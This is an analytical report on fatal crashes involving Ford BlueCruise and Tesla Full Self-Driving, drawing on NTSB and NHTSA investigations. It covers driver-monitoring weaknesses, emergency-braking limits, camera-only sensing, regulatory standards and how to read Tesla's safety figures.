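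In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois asked the government to act on the misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. He cited 43 videos collected by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026, in which people appear to be asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. A few dozen clips from a fleet of millions cannot show whether the problem is growing, and some may be staged. In his letter, he also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera obstructed. NHTSA's engineers had tested this in 2024, and his question suggests that the agency had not yet given a clear public answer.

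## Ford BlueCruise and stopped cars at night

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers for a better way to monitor drivers than measuring the force of their hands on the wheel. Ford did not sell partial automation at the time. When it later introduced BlueCruise, the system had two safeguards of the kind the NTSB wanted. A camera tracks the driver's gaze, and hands-free driving works only on mapped highways with entry and exit ramps.

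In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode drove at more than 70 mph into cars that had stopped in their lane at night. The crashes killed three people. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026).

### San Antonio and Philadelphia

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a 44-year-old man was driving back to Houston on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, following navigation directions to a charging station. His car was in the centre lane at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph above the limit. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The road was dry, straight and lit, and he had a clear line of sight to the Honda for 396 metres, or about 12 seconds. His car hit the Honda and killed its driver.

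Another driver, who estimated that she reached the Honda 5 to 15 seconds before the Ford, avoided it with a quick lane change. The Ford driver told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Neither driver remembered seeing any rear lights on the Honda, although some were probably on.

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving through a work zone with a 45 mph limit on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Her car was travelling at 72.4 mph when it hit a Hyundai Elantra stopped in the left lane behind a broken-down Toyota Prius. The crash killed the Elantra's driver, who had stopped to help and was getting out of his car, and the Prius driver, who was standing beside it.

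The road in Philadelphia curved and passed over a crest, but with no traffic in the way, the driver would still have had a line of sight to the Elantra of at least 160 metres. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of her swerved round the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra until it swerved, but investigators could not tell because the Ford's recording of the traffic ahead begins only two seconds before the impact.

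### How much time the drivers had

At 74.7 mph a car covers 33 metres every second. The driver needs some of that distance to react. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a sudden hazard after looking inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds. After looking inside for more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds. The NTSB assumes that a car like the Mach-E can brake at 1 g, or 9.8 metres per second squared, on a dry road, once the brakes have had 0.2 seconds to build up pressure. In metres, this gives

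stopping distance = v × (r + 0.2) + v² ÷ (2 × 9.8)

where v is the speed in metres per second and r the reaction time in seconds.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia | Philadelphia at the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph | 45 mph |
| Stopping distance, 1.5-second reaction | 114 m | 108 m | 55 m |
| Stopping distance, 2-second reaction | 130 m | 125 m | 65 m |
| Line of sight to the stopped car, without other traffic | 396 m | At least 160 m | At least 160 m |
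| Time to spare with a 2-second reaction, without other traffic | 8 seconds | At least 1.1 seconds | At least 4.7 seconds |

The San Antonio driver could have looked at his screen for several seconds, looked up and still stopped. The Philadelphia driver had at least a second to spare if nothing blocked her view, but perhaps none if the Genesis blocked it. The NTSB concluded that both drivers had an adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and start to avoid it. That is clearly right for San Antonio. Whether it is right for Philadelphia depends largely on the driver's speed, because she would have had far more time at 45 mph.

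Steering into the next lane takes less distance than stopping, and both drivers who came upon the stopped cars earlier did so. But one of them crashed, so swerving at the last moment is not a reliable way to avoid a collision.

### Why the cars did not brake

Adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that controls speed, does not slow down for a stationary vehicle when the car is going over 65 mph. Ford counts a vehicle as stationary if the sensors have never detected it moving. The company chose this limit to avoid needless braking for signs and bridges, the same problem that led makers to discard stationary radar echoes. BlueCruise would therefore have kept driving towards both stopped cars even if its sensors had detected them perfectly. Ford does not state this limit in the owner's manual.

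Only two other functions, forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, could have helped. Emergency braking activates only if the combined camera and radar data identify an obstacle with a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The log from Philadelphia shows how far the system's confidence was below 5.

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle detected ahead | Confidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
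| 2.0 to 1.8 | Moving, 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right | 0 | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | 0 | None |
| 0.4 | Stationary, 15 m ahead | 0 | None |
| 0.2 | Stationary, 8 m ahead | 0 | None |
| 0 | Stationary, at the bumper | 0 | Requests a collision warning |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, which had already left the lane. The camera never detected a threat, so the late detection of the Elantra probably came from the radar. It was of little use by then, because full braking from 0.4 seconds before the impact would have cut the speed by only about 4 mph.

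The camera received enough light. Although the image it saved one second before the impact measures only 120 by 160 pixels, investigators could make out the Elantra about 30 metres ahead and what appeared to be the shape of a person next to it. The investigators knew what to look for, but the image still suggests that the software misinterpreted the scene, as a segmentation model did when it labelled the armchair as road.

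In San Antonio, the module that should have stored these data recorded nothing, so it is unclear whether the sensors detected the Honda. Other records show that emergency braking was switched on but that the system never requested braking.

Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake when the car using them is travelling at high speed at night. Safety tests at the time did not require this. The 2022 Mach-E did well in them, but the US government and the IIHS tested emergency braking for a stopped car at no more than 25 mph, and Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme for new cars, tested it at up to 50 mph. A car must lose nine times as much energy to stop from 75 mph as from 25 mph.

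The NTSB concluded that both scenes were probably beyond what the cars' warning and braking systems could handle. Drivers would not have learned this from the owner's manual. Ford states there that emergency braking can detect stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, and warns more generally that it may work less well in conditions such as darkness.

### The federal emergency-braking standard

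In May 2024, two months after the Philadelphia crash, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles. At speeds up to 62 mph, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one. Between 62 and 90 mph, it must brake before the impact, but the standard does not specify how much it must slow down. These requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights. The car must also avoid hitting pedestrians at speeds up to 45 mph.

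The standard would have required a car travelling at the posted limit of 45 mph to stop before reaching the Elantra, but at the two Fords' actual speeds, it would have required the car only to brake.

Braking too late to avoid a crash could still save lives. A car braking at 1 g from 62 mph has to start about 45 metres away to avoid a collision. The NTSB calculates that a car at 74 mph that started braking at the same distance would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph. The risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision would then fall from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent, according to a study of crash data by Doecke and others that the NTSB cites. But the standard doesn't require a car at 74 mph to brake that early, and the NTSB calls the benefit at such speeds speculative.

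When the NTSB published its findings in March 2026, most new vehicles had until 1 September 2029 to meet NHTSA's braking standard. In November 2024, NHTSA had rejected a petition to reconsider the standard and made only minor changes. The standard does not cover cars built before the deadline, so many cars without this level of braking will remain on the road well into the 2030s.

### How gaze-based monitoring works

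If the car is unlikely to brake for a stopped vehicle, everything depends on the driver. BlueCruise checks on him in several steps:

1. A camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face whenever BlueCruise is on.
2. Software estimates the position of his head and the direction of his gaze, with an error of up to about 4 degrees.
3. The software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the central screen, a side window or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as the road.
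4. If the gaze stays off the windscreen for five seconds, the car displays a message and usually sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the chime follows three seconds later.
5. If he still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert that he can feel. Finally it slows to about 6 mph or stops.
6. A look at the windscreen of at least 0.2 seconds resets the five-second timer.

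Ford's driver-facing camera measures attention more directly than steering-wheel torque does, and the NTSB calls Ford's approach an improvement over systems that rely on torque alone. But the camera measures where the driver's eyes are pointing, which does not always show what he is paying attention to.

The monitor is also not designed to detect alcohol impairment or drowsiness. Ford has a separate drowsiness function, but it analyses how the driver steers, so it cannot work while BlueCruise is steering.

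### Glances that reset the timer

In the last five seconds before the impact, the San Antonio driver looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. His glances at the road add up to one second, although the NTSB gives a total of 0.4 seconds elsewhere in its findings. Each glance at the road reset the monitor's timer. The monitor gave no alert during this time and rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

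People can sometimes recognise a hazard in a glance this short, but mainly when they expect one. In a laboratory study by Wolfe and others, half of the scenes contained a hazard, and people recognised most of the hazards from less than half a second of video. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe put hazards in only 1 percent of scenes, people who had a brief look at each scene missed 57 percent of the obvious ones. An almost empty motorway at night is much closer to the second experiment. A stopped car is also harder to recognise than something that suddenly enters the lane, because the driver has to notice that its image is growing.

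Ford's rule would even allow a driver to look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. The driver would be watching the road 4 percent of the time. At 74.7 mph, the car would travel 160 metres each time the driver looked away, which is more than its stopping distance.

The monitor did alert the San Antonio driver twice for longer looks away, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. At the second alert, he was still about 267 metres from the Honda, twice the distance he needed. He presumably looked up, since the alert does not seem to have escalated, but the system required a glance of only a fifth of a second. The alert came early enough to prevent the crash, but it failed because it did not make him keep looking.

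The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That period is slightly too short, because most of the look away that triggered the earlier alert must have come before it. The same total spread over the last 34 to 37 seconds fits the records better, and still means he was looking away for roughly half the time.

### The phone that counted as the road

In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded that the driver was looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the impact, and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph the camera took two seconds before the impact shows her left hand near the top of the steering wheel, holding a dark, rectangular object that looks like a phone. About 26 seconds before the impact, the camera had alerted her for looking away, and the NTSB thinks she was probably holding the phone where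 it would not trigger another alert.

Investigators tested this possibility at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, in November 2024. They seated a man in a stationary 2022 Mach-E and adjusted the steering column and his posture until the camera's view matched the photograph from the crash. He then looked at markers and at a phone while the investigators recorded which zone the monitor assigned to each look.

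| Where the man looked | No phone in his hands | Phone held upright | Phone held sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreen, just above its lower edge | Windscreen | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Just below the windscreen, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Just below the windscreen, left | Instruments | Instruments | Switched between instruments and windscreen |
| Top of the steering wheel | Instruments | – | – |
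| Phone at the top of the wheel | – | Windscreen | Windscreen |

The monitor was accurate for almost every marker, but it counted both looks at the phone as looks at the road. It correctly classed a look at the bare top of the wheel, so the errors probably occurred because the phone stood higher than the wheel and raised the man's gaze into the windscreen zone. The camera could not detect the phone itself because it faces the driver and does not cover the space between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

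The monitor also makes a look-alike error, because it measures the direction of a person's gaze but not its distance. It can't distinguish eyes focused on a phone from eyes focused on the road behind the phone. A driver-assistance system makes a similar mistake when it places the moon 33 metres ahead.

In principle, the driver's eyes provide a clue, because they turn inwards to focus on something close. For a phone half a metre away, each eye turns by about 3.6 degrees, assuming the pupils are 6.3 centimetres apart. That is less than the camera's maximum error of about 4 degrees, so the system would probably need a more precise camera, or one that can see the driver's hands and the phone.

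The test used one man, 3 inches taller than the driver in the crash, in a stationary car. It is good evidence that the monitor could be fooled in this way, but it doesn't prove that she was looking at her phone. Her phone records show no call or message at the time of the crash, and neither the NTSB nor the police could check whether she was using the phone for something else.

### How Euro NCAP and the IIHS test monitoring

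Euro NCAP gives its top ratings only to cars that track the driver's eyes, and its current criteria are stricter than Ford's were.

| Behaviour | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
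| Phone near the top of the steering wheel | Counted as looking at the road | The car must detect it |

In San Antonio, a three-second limit would have triggered the later alert at least two seconds sooner, when the car was 67 metres further away. The limit would not have triggered an alert for any of the driver's looks away from the road in the last five seconds, because the longest lasted 1.6 seconds. The rule for repeated looks was designed for this pattern. Whether that rule would have triggered another alert depends on whether the driver looked at the road for two full seconds between looks away, and the available data do not show this.

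The IIHS published its own test in March 2024, which is partly a test of deliberate misuse. It checks how accurately the system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether the system detects a driver holding an object the size and shape of a phone, and whether the driver can fool the hands-on-wheel check by hanging a weight on the wheel.

The NTSB reports that the IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems. But a system can compare well with its rivals without being good at keeping drivers attentive. The two organisations also rated some of the same cars differently, which suggests that they disagree about what makes such a system safe.

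Euro NCAP has also begun to test how adaptive cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle, at speeds up to 81 mph. The IIHS, Consumer Reports and the US government's rating programme do not test this. Such a test would show buyers that a car does not slow for stopped vehicles when it is travelling above 65 mph.

### Drink, speed and distraction

Alcohol played a different part in each crash. The Honda's driver in San Antonio had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is intoxicated. His drinking may be why he stopped on a motorway, though investigators could not establish the reason. Police found no sign that the Ford driver had been drinking.

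In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford driver had been drinking. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol level was between 0.14 and 0.19 when she crashed. The legal limit is 0.08. A blood test also found cannabis. She was later charged with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending, with no trial date, when Newsday reported on it.

A sober driver who was watching the road would have had a better chance of avoiding this crash. But drunk drivers will use driver assistance, and some may trust it to get them home. A system that depends on the driver to catch its errors is weakest when the driver is drunk, and BlueCruise could not detect drunkenness. Congress had ordered NHTSA to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring technology to prevent impaired driving in all new cars. NHTSA missed the deadline, and the NTSB repeated its call for such equipment.

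Ford's design also let the car go too fast. The Mach-E has an optional function that reads speed limits from signs and maps and adjusts the cruising speed. BlueCruise works without it, and even with it on, the driver can set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit. The car was going faster than the 65 mph this would have allowed in the work zone, so the function was almost certainly off. BlueCruise can also operate with emergency braking switched off, although both drivers had left the braking on.

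The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the drivers' failure to respond, which it linked to overreliance on BlueCruise and, in Philadelphia, also to alcohol. Contributing factors included the system's inability to detect the stopped car in San Antonio and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise in Philadelphia.

### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB asked Ford to make its driver monitor count repeated short distractions, distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone in front of it, and time alerts to keep glances away from the road as short as possible. It also asked Ford to require emergency braking to be enabled whenever BlueCruise is on and to limit speeding more tightly. These requests apply only to new vehicles. Ford said in 2025 that 2.5 million vehicles had BlueCruise, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding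 Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). Many cars may therefore keep the older design even if Ford complies fully.

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. It asked the Department of Transportation to publish guidelines for such systems, including maximum speeds. The NTSB also wants cars to record more data and to notify the maker automatically after a serious crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

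Such gaps distort comparisons between makers. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA. Tesla reported 2,439, most of which it learned about from data its cars transmitted.

Before the NTSB's hearing, Ford described BlueCruise as "a convenience feature designed in accordance with industry standards", Claims Journal reported. The evidence fits that description fairly well. An IIHS comparison of Nissan and BMW cars, which the NTSB cites, found that cars with partial automation did not have a lower crash rate than similar cars with only crash-avoidance functions. But if the benefit is mainly convenience, even a small added risk is harder to justify.

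Ford responded to the findings by saying that no quality defects in BlueCruise had come to light, according to the news aggregator Particle News. This may be right in a narrow sense, because much of what went wrong resulted from Ford's deliberate choices of a 65 mph limit for stationary vehicles and a timer that a brief glance can reset. The NTSB objects to these choices rather than to how Ford implemented them, much as NHTSA objected to the design of Autopilot.

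Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can order a recall. WardsAuto reported that NHTSA's defects office had opened its own investigation of the crashes. The office later escalated it, according to a Carscoops headline. After the NTSB announced its findings, NHTSA said it would review them.

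## Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), 2023 to 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives in towns as well as on highways, while BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on mapped highways. In towns, FSD has to handle red lights, oncoming traffic and level crossings, so its driver has more kinds of error to watch for. Since 2023, Tesla has rebuilt much of the software, and NHTSA has opened two investigations of FSD, one into crashes in glare, fog and dust and the other into traffic violations.

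### Cameras without radar

Tesla stopped fitting radar in 2021 and later switched it off in cars that had it. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Elon Musk wrote that cameras had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He added that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough.

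A second sensor can make a system worse, for example if radar echoes make the car brake for bridges. But Musk's claim is about overall performance, and radar helps most in fog, where only a small share of driving happens. A sensor that does slight harm on clear days and prevents crashes in fog could lower the average score and still be worth having. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because a person who can't see far in fog usually notices and slows down.

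### Occupancy networks

In 2022 Tesla's engineers presented an occupancy network, which estimates which blocks of space around the car are filled, without classifying the objects in them. It combines images from all the cameras to compute the probability that each block is filled, and can also estimate how the contents are moving. The network learns from recordings in which the shape of the scene is known, for example because the car later passed an object and filmed it from other angles.

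A space 80 metres long, 80 metres wide and 5 metres high contains about 1.2 million blocks measuring 30 centimetres on a side. Halving the blocks' sides multiplies that number by eight, so computing power limits how fine the grid can be. A chain or a barrier arm may be much thinner than a block.

This approach should help the system detect objects of unfamiliar kinds or shapes, such as an armchair or the side of a trailer. It should also help with the vans on the Li Auto billboard, if the network recognises that they are part of a flat panel above the road. It helps much less with the restaurant logo, because a restaurant sign and a stop sign both fill space beside the road, so detecting that the space is filled does not show whether the car must stop.

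The car also still needs to label some objects, because a plastic bag and a lump of concrete may fill the same blocks, but only the concrete justifies hard braking. Since the network works from camera images, blocks can appear empty when they contain a trailer that blends into a bright sky or a car hidden by fog.

### End-to-end networks

With version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla replaced much of its hand-written driving code with an end-to-end network trained largely on recordings of people driving. This changes what counts as an error in training. If a recording shows a low yellow moon and the driver keeps the same speed, training corrects a network that would have braked, even though nobody labelled the moon. The same applies to a stop sign on a billboard or a truck carrying traffic lights.

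End-to-end training should therefore reduce braking for look-alikes that drivers often pass. It is less reliable in rare situations. Recordings also show what drivers did but not why, so if most recorded drivers stop at a level crossing behind another car, the network can learn to stop for the car instead of the crossing lights. PlanT 2.0 made a similar mistake in simulation when it learned to change lanes for cones.

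End-to-end networks also make errors harder to trace. After the Tempe crash, investigators could see from the Uber car's log how each new label changed Elaine Herzberg's predicted path. An end-to-end network passes millions of numbers between its layers, and most have no named meaning. Engineers can identify the cause of an error by editing the moon out of a recording and checking whether the network still brakes, but they have to suspect the moon first. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the network.

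Version 15, which Tesla began releasing to a first group of customers on 21 November 2026, takes this further. Its new display, Tesla Reality View, replaces "all of the explicit model signals" with a single end-to-end visualisation, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The old display drew the cars, lanes and signals that the software had detected, so an owner in 2021 could see that his car had mistaken the moon for a traffic light. The new one shows a realistic generated video of the surroundings, with arrows for the car's intended turns. Tesla says the network that drives the car also generates the video. But a generated scene can look convincing where it is wrong, and it is unclear how closely the video matches the information the car uses to steer and brake.

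### The inquiry into glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD on had entered an area of poor visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002.

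| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered | About 2.4 million | About 3.2 million |
| Crashes counted | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged defect | FSD does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD does not detect that its view is degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the degradation detection system, software that Tesla added when it gave up radar and that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

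The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA opened the engineering analysis with a second document of the same title, in which it extends its concern to the updated system and lists six more recent incidents to examine. NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

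NHTSA believes crashes with FSD on may have been under-reported during part of the period, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all of them in a uniform way.

### Failing to see and failing to notice it

The new wording of the alleged defect distinguishes between failing to detect a vehicle hidden by fog and failing to recognise that fog has shortened the cameras' view. A system that recognises its reduced view can still slow the car or ask the driver to take over, even if it cannot detect the vehicle ahead. Otherwise, it treats the absence of detections as an empty road and maintains the car's speed.

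Fog weakens contrast with distance roughly as follows:

contrast at a distance = original contrast × e^(−3 × distance ÷ visibility)

Suppose visibility is 100 metres and a dark car differs from its background by 100 brightness levels at close range. The difference falls to 22 levels at 50 metres and 5 at 100 metres. If the network needs a difference of 20 levels to detect the car, it can detect it up to about 54 metres away. A comfortable stop from 65 mph takes about 87 metres on a dry road, according to the formula that Vassilev and colleagues use. A system that accounted for this limit could slow to 48 mph, which would let it stop within 54 metres.

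The car can't tell that from its list of detected objects, because the list is empty both when the road is clear and when a car is hidden. It has to judge the image itself, for example by checking whether lane markings fade sooner than usual or a large area is uniformly bright. Another classifier makes that judgement, and it can also raise false alarms or miss real problems. If its threshold for warning is too low, it will warn in every light mist and drivers will learn to ignore it, but a threshold that requires certainty will make the warning come too late.

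The driver is supposed to be watching and can see the fog too, but he cannot tell how well the cameras are working. A low sun may blind a camera while the driver, with the visor down, sees well enough, and the car may have driven him through the same glare many times without trouble. In its letter of July 2026, NHTSA suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were impairing FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene.

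Tesla says it has solved the problem of glare with "direct photon-counting", which probably means that the network receives the sensor's raw measurements instead of a processed image. Processing discards some differences between very bright areas, so raw measurements could recover an outline that would otherwise be lost. They could not recover an outline where the sensor had reached its limit, and they would do little about dust that blocks light before it reaches the sensor. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and for an assessment of whether photon-counting would have helped in each crash.

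### "Radar Saves Us"

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA also asks about "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted earlier in the inquiry. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limitations of a camera-only system. The agency wants the supporting test records and all internal emails and meeting notes that discuss the document.

The title suggests that someone at Tesla thought radar prevented crashes or compensated for a weakness of the cameras. But the letter does not reproduce the document's contents, which could be a list of near misses, a proposal to bring radar back or an argument that Tesla later rejected. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the inquiry's public page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

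Most usefully, NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after the condition comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver and disengage. The agency also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. With the two times, it could calculate whether an attentive driver would have had time to stop.

NHTSA also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking at the road will probably hear a chime but may miss a yellow message on a screen. The agency asks how Tesla reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether this made FSD miss more real hazards.

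The letter lists 15 public statements, and Tesla was asked whether each implies more capability than the car has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk responded to a video about FSD's problems with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". When an owner asked whether he could text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026.

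### Red lights and oncoming lanes

NHTSA opened its other investigation, PE25012, in October 2025. The agency was then reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations with FSD on, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Carrier Management (2025). In six of the reports, the car ran a red light at a junction and then collided with other vehicles. The inquiry covers nearly 2.9 million cars, according to Phonandroid's *Deux ans plus tard, le FSD de Tesla n'a toujours pas réglé* (2026), which mistakenly describes all 58 reports as accidents.

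These are allegations under examination, not findings of a defect. They mostly describe cars that ran red lights or changed lanes into oncoming traffic. The Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3* quotes NHTSA's opening document, which mentions 18 complaints and one media report about cars at red lights, including some that did not stay stopped until the light changed.

A car that stops at a red light and then sets off probably detected the light at first. It may then have lost sight of the red light, or responded to a green light meant for another lane. Responding to the wrong light would resemble the error with the truck, since the car would have recognised a real green light that did not apply to it. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA says it will assess both whether FSD detects signals, signs and lane markings accurately and whether it responds to them appropriately.

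Both kinds of violation leave the driver little time. A car accelerating from a standstill at 2 metres per second squared travels 4 metres in two seconds, which may be enough to enter the junction. A driver waiting at a red light has good reason to expect nothing to happen until it changes, so he is likely to look away. If the car is in the oncoming lane, it and an approaching car, each travelling at 40 mph, close a gap of 100 metres in 2.8 seconds.

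### Level crossings

Owners have reported for at least two years that FSD fails to stop for trains. According to Jalopnik's *Stopping Safely At A Railroad Crossing Still Too Much*, a train clipped a car in Pennsylvania in 2025 after the driver let FSD take the car onto the tracks. In March 2026 an owner in West Covina, California, filmed his Tesla driving through closing barriers at 23 mph without slowing. Phonandroid describes a similar incident in Texas a month later, in which the barrier hit the car's window.

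The latest of these videos, from 26 August 2026, shows a car running version 14.3.7. The crossing lights were flashing and the train was sounding its horn. The car slowed to about 15 km/h (9 mph), then began to cross, and the driver braked. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, also attributes this account to the driver. Phonandroid reports that NBC News has counted more than 40 accounts of Teslas having trouble near railway lines.

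American crossings typically have two red lamps that flash in turn. At an ordinary junction, a flashing red light means that drivers must stop, then may proceed when the way is clear. A network that mistook the crossing signal for the junction signal would slow down and then go, much as the car in the August video did, but this explanation is only a guess from the car's behaviour. The barrier is also hard to detect, because an arm 10 centimetres thick is only 2.5 pixels high at 40 metres in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Training recordings probably contain few active crossings, since most drivers seldom meet a train.

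A driver who is watching can usually correct this error. At 9 mph he needs about 5 metres to stop, including one second to react, and at 23 mph about 17 metres with hard braking. The lights, barriers and horn warn him well before the train arrives. But he may wait to see whether the car will stop, as some drivers did in the experiments by Victor and colleagues, and if the car is slowing, he has reason to think it will.

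The videos show that the failure has persisted through several versions, but not how often it occurs at crossings when a train is coming. A video of the road also may not prove that FSD was on. NHTSA could establish both facts from Tesla's records. In its opening document for PE25012, the agency says the inquiry can include approaches to railway crossings if the same behaviour arises there. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal have asked for an investigation devoted to railway crossings.

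### Fatal crashes with redacted records

Carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but the public versions of Tesla's reports often omit the facts needed to explain the crashes. On 6 October 2025 a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, where a lorry hit it and pushed it into another. On 31 October another Model 3 stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports that driver assistance was on in both cars, according to Popa (2026) in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. But Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version and the field about where the system was designed to operate.

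These cars could have stopped because of a false detection, or because a Tesla slows itself when its driver stops responding to warnings. The second explanation would mean that the driver had already fallen asleep or become ill. The two explanations call for quite different remedies, but the published records do not show which is right, or whether the cars were using FSD or the simpler Autopilot.

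This distinction also matters in Buena Vista, New Jersey, where a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's data confirm driver assistance was on. If it was FSD, the system failed at something it was built to do. If it was basic Autopilot, which is not meant to stop for signs, the question is why the car let the driver use it there. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe the same difficulty with redacted records in three other cases.

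### The crash in Katy, Texas

Early reports of a crash can also blame the system too quickly. On 19 June 2026 a Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. Avila's family said the driver told police that he had engaged Autopilot, The Straits Times reported in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*.

Data from the car show that the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit. The data support the account Tesla gave four days after the crash. Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash* notes that the NTSB's report is preliminary and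 does not yet name a probable cause. Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter.

Tesla has good reason to let the accelerator override the software, because the driver can then keep moving when the car brakes for the moon or a billboard. But pressing the pedal can also cause a crash that the software would not have caused. A system could still treat a brief press at 40 mph differently from full acceleration towards a house.

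### What Tesla's safety figures measure

In October 2026 Tesla published these figures for North America, covering twelve months.

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| FSD on | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety functions | 2,031,221 |
| Average US driver, by Tesla's estimate | 660,164 |

Tesla uses the first and last figures to claim that FSD is nine times safer than a human driver. The comparison with manually driven Teslas is fairer, because the cars are similar in age and equipment, and it reduces the advantage to about three times. No independent auditor has checked the figures. NHTSA's finding that Tesla could not identify crashes uniformly is another reason for an audit, although it concerns only part of an earlier period.

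Even a threefold difference may not come entirely from FSD. Suppose manual driving and FSD are equally safe, with one major collision per 8 million miles on motorways and one per million miles on other roads. If 58 percent of manual miles and 95 percent of FSD miles are on motorways, manual driving will average about 2 million miles per collision and FSD about 6 million. The real difference in motorway share is probably smaller, since owners also buy FSD to drive in towns. But drivers may also switch it off in snow, at roadworks or wherever they distrust it, which leaves more of the difficult miles to manual driving.

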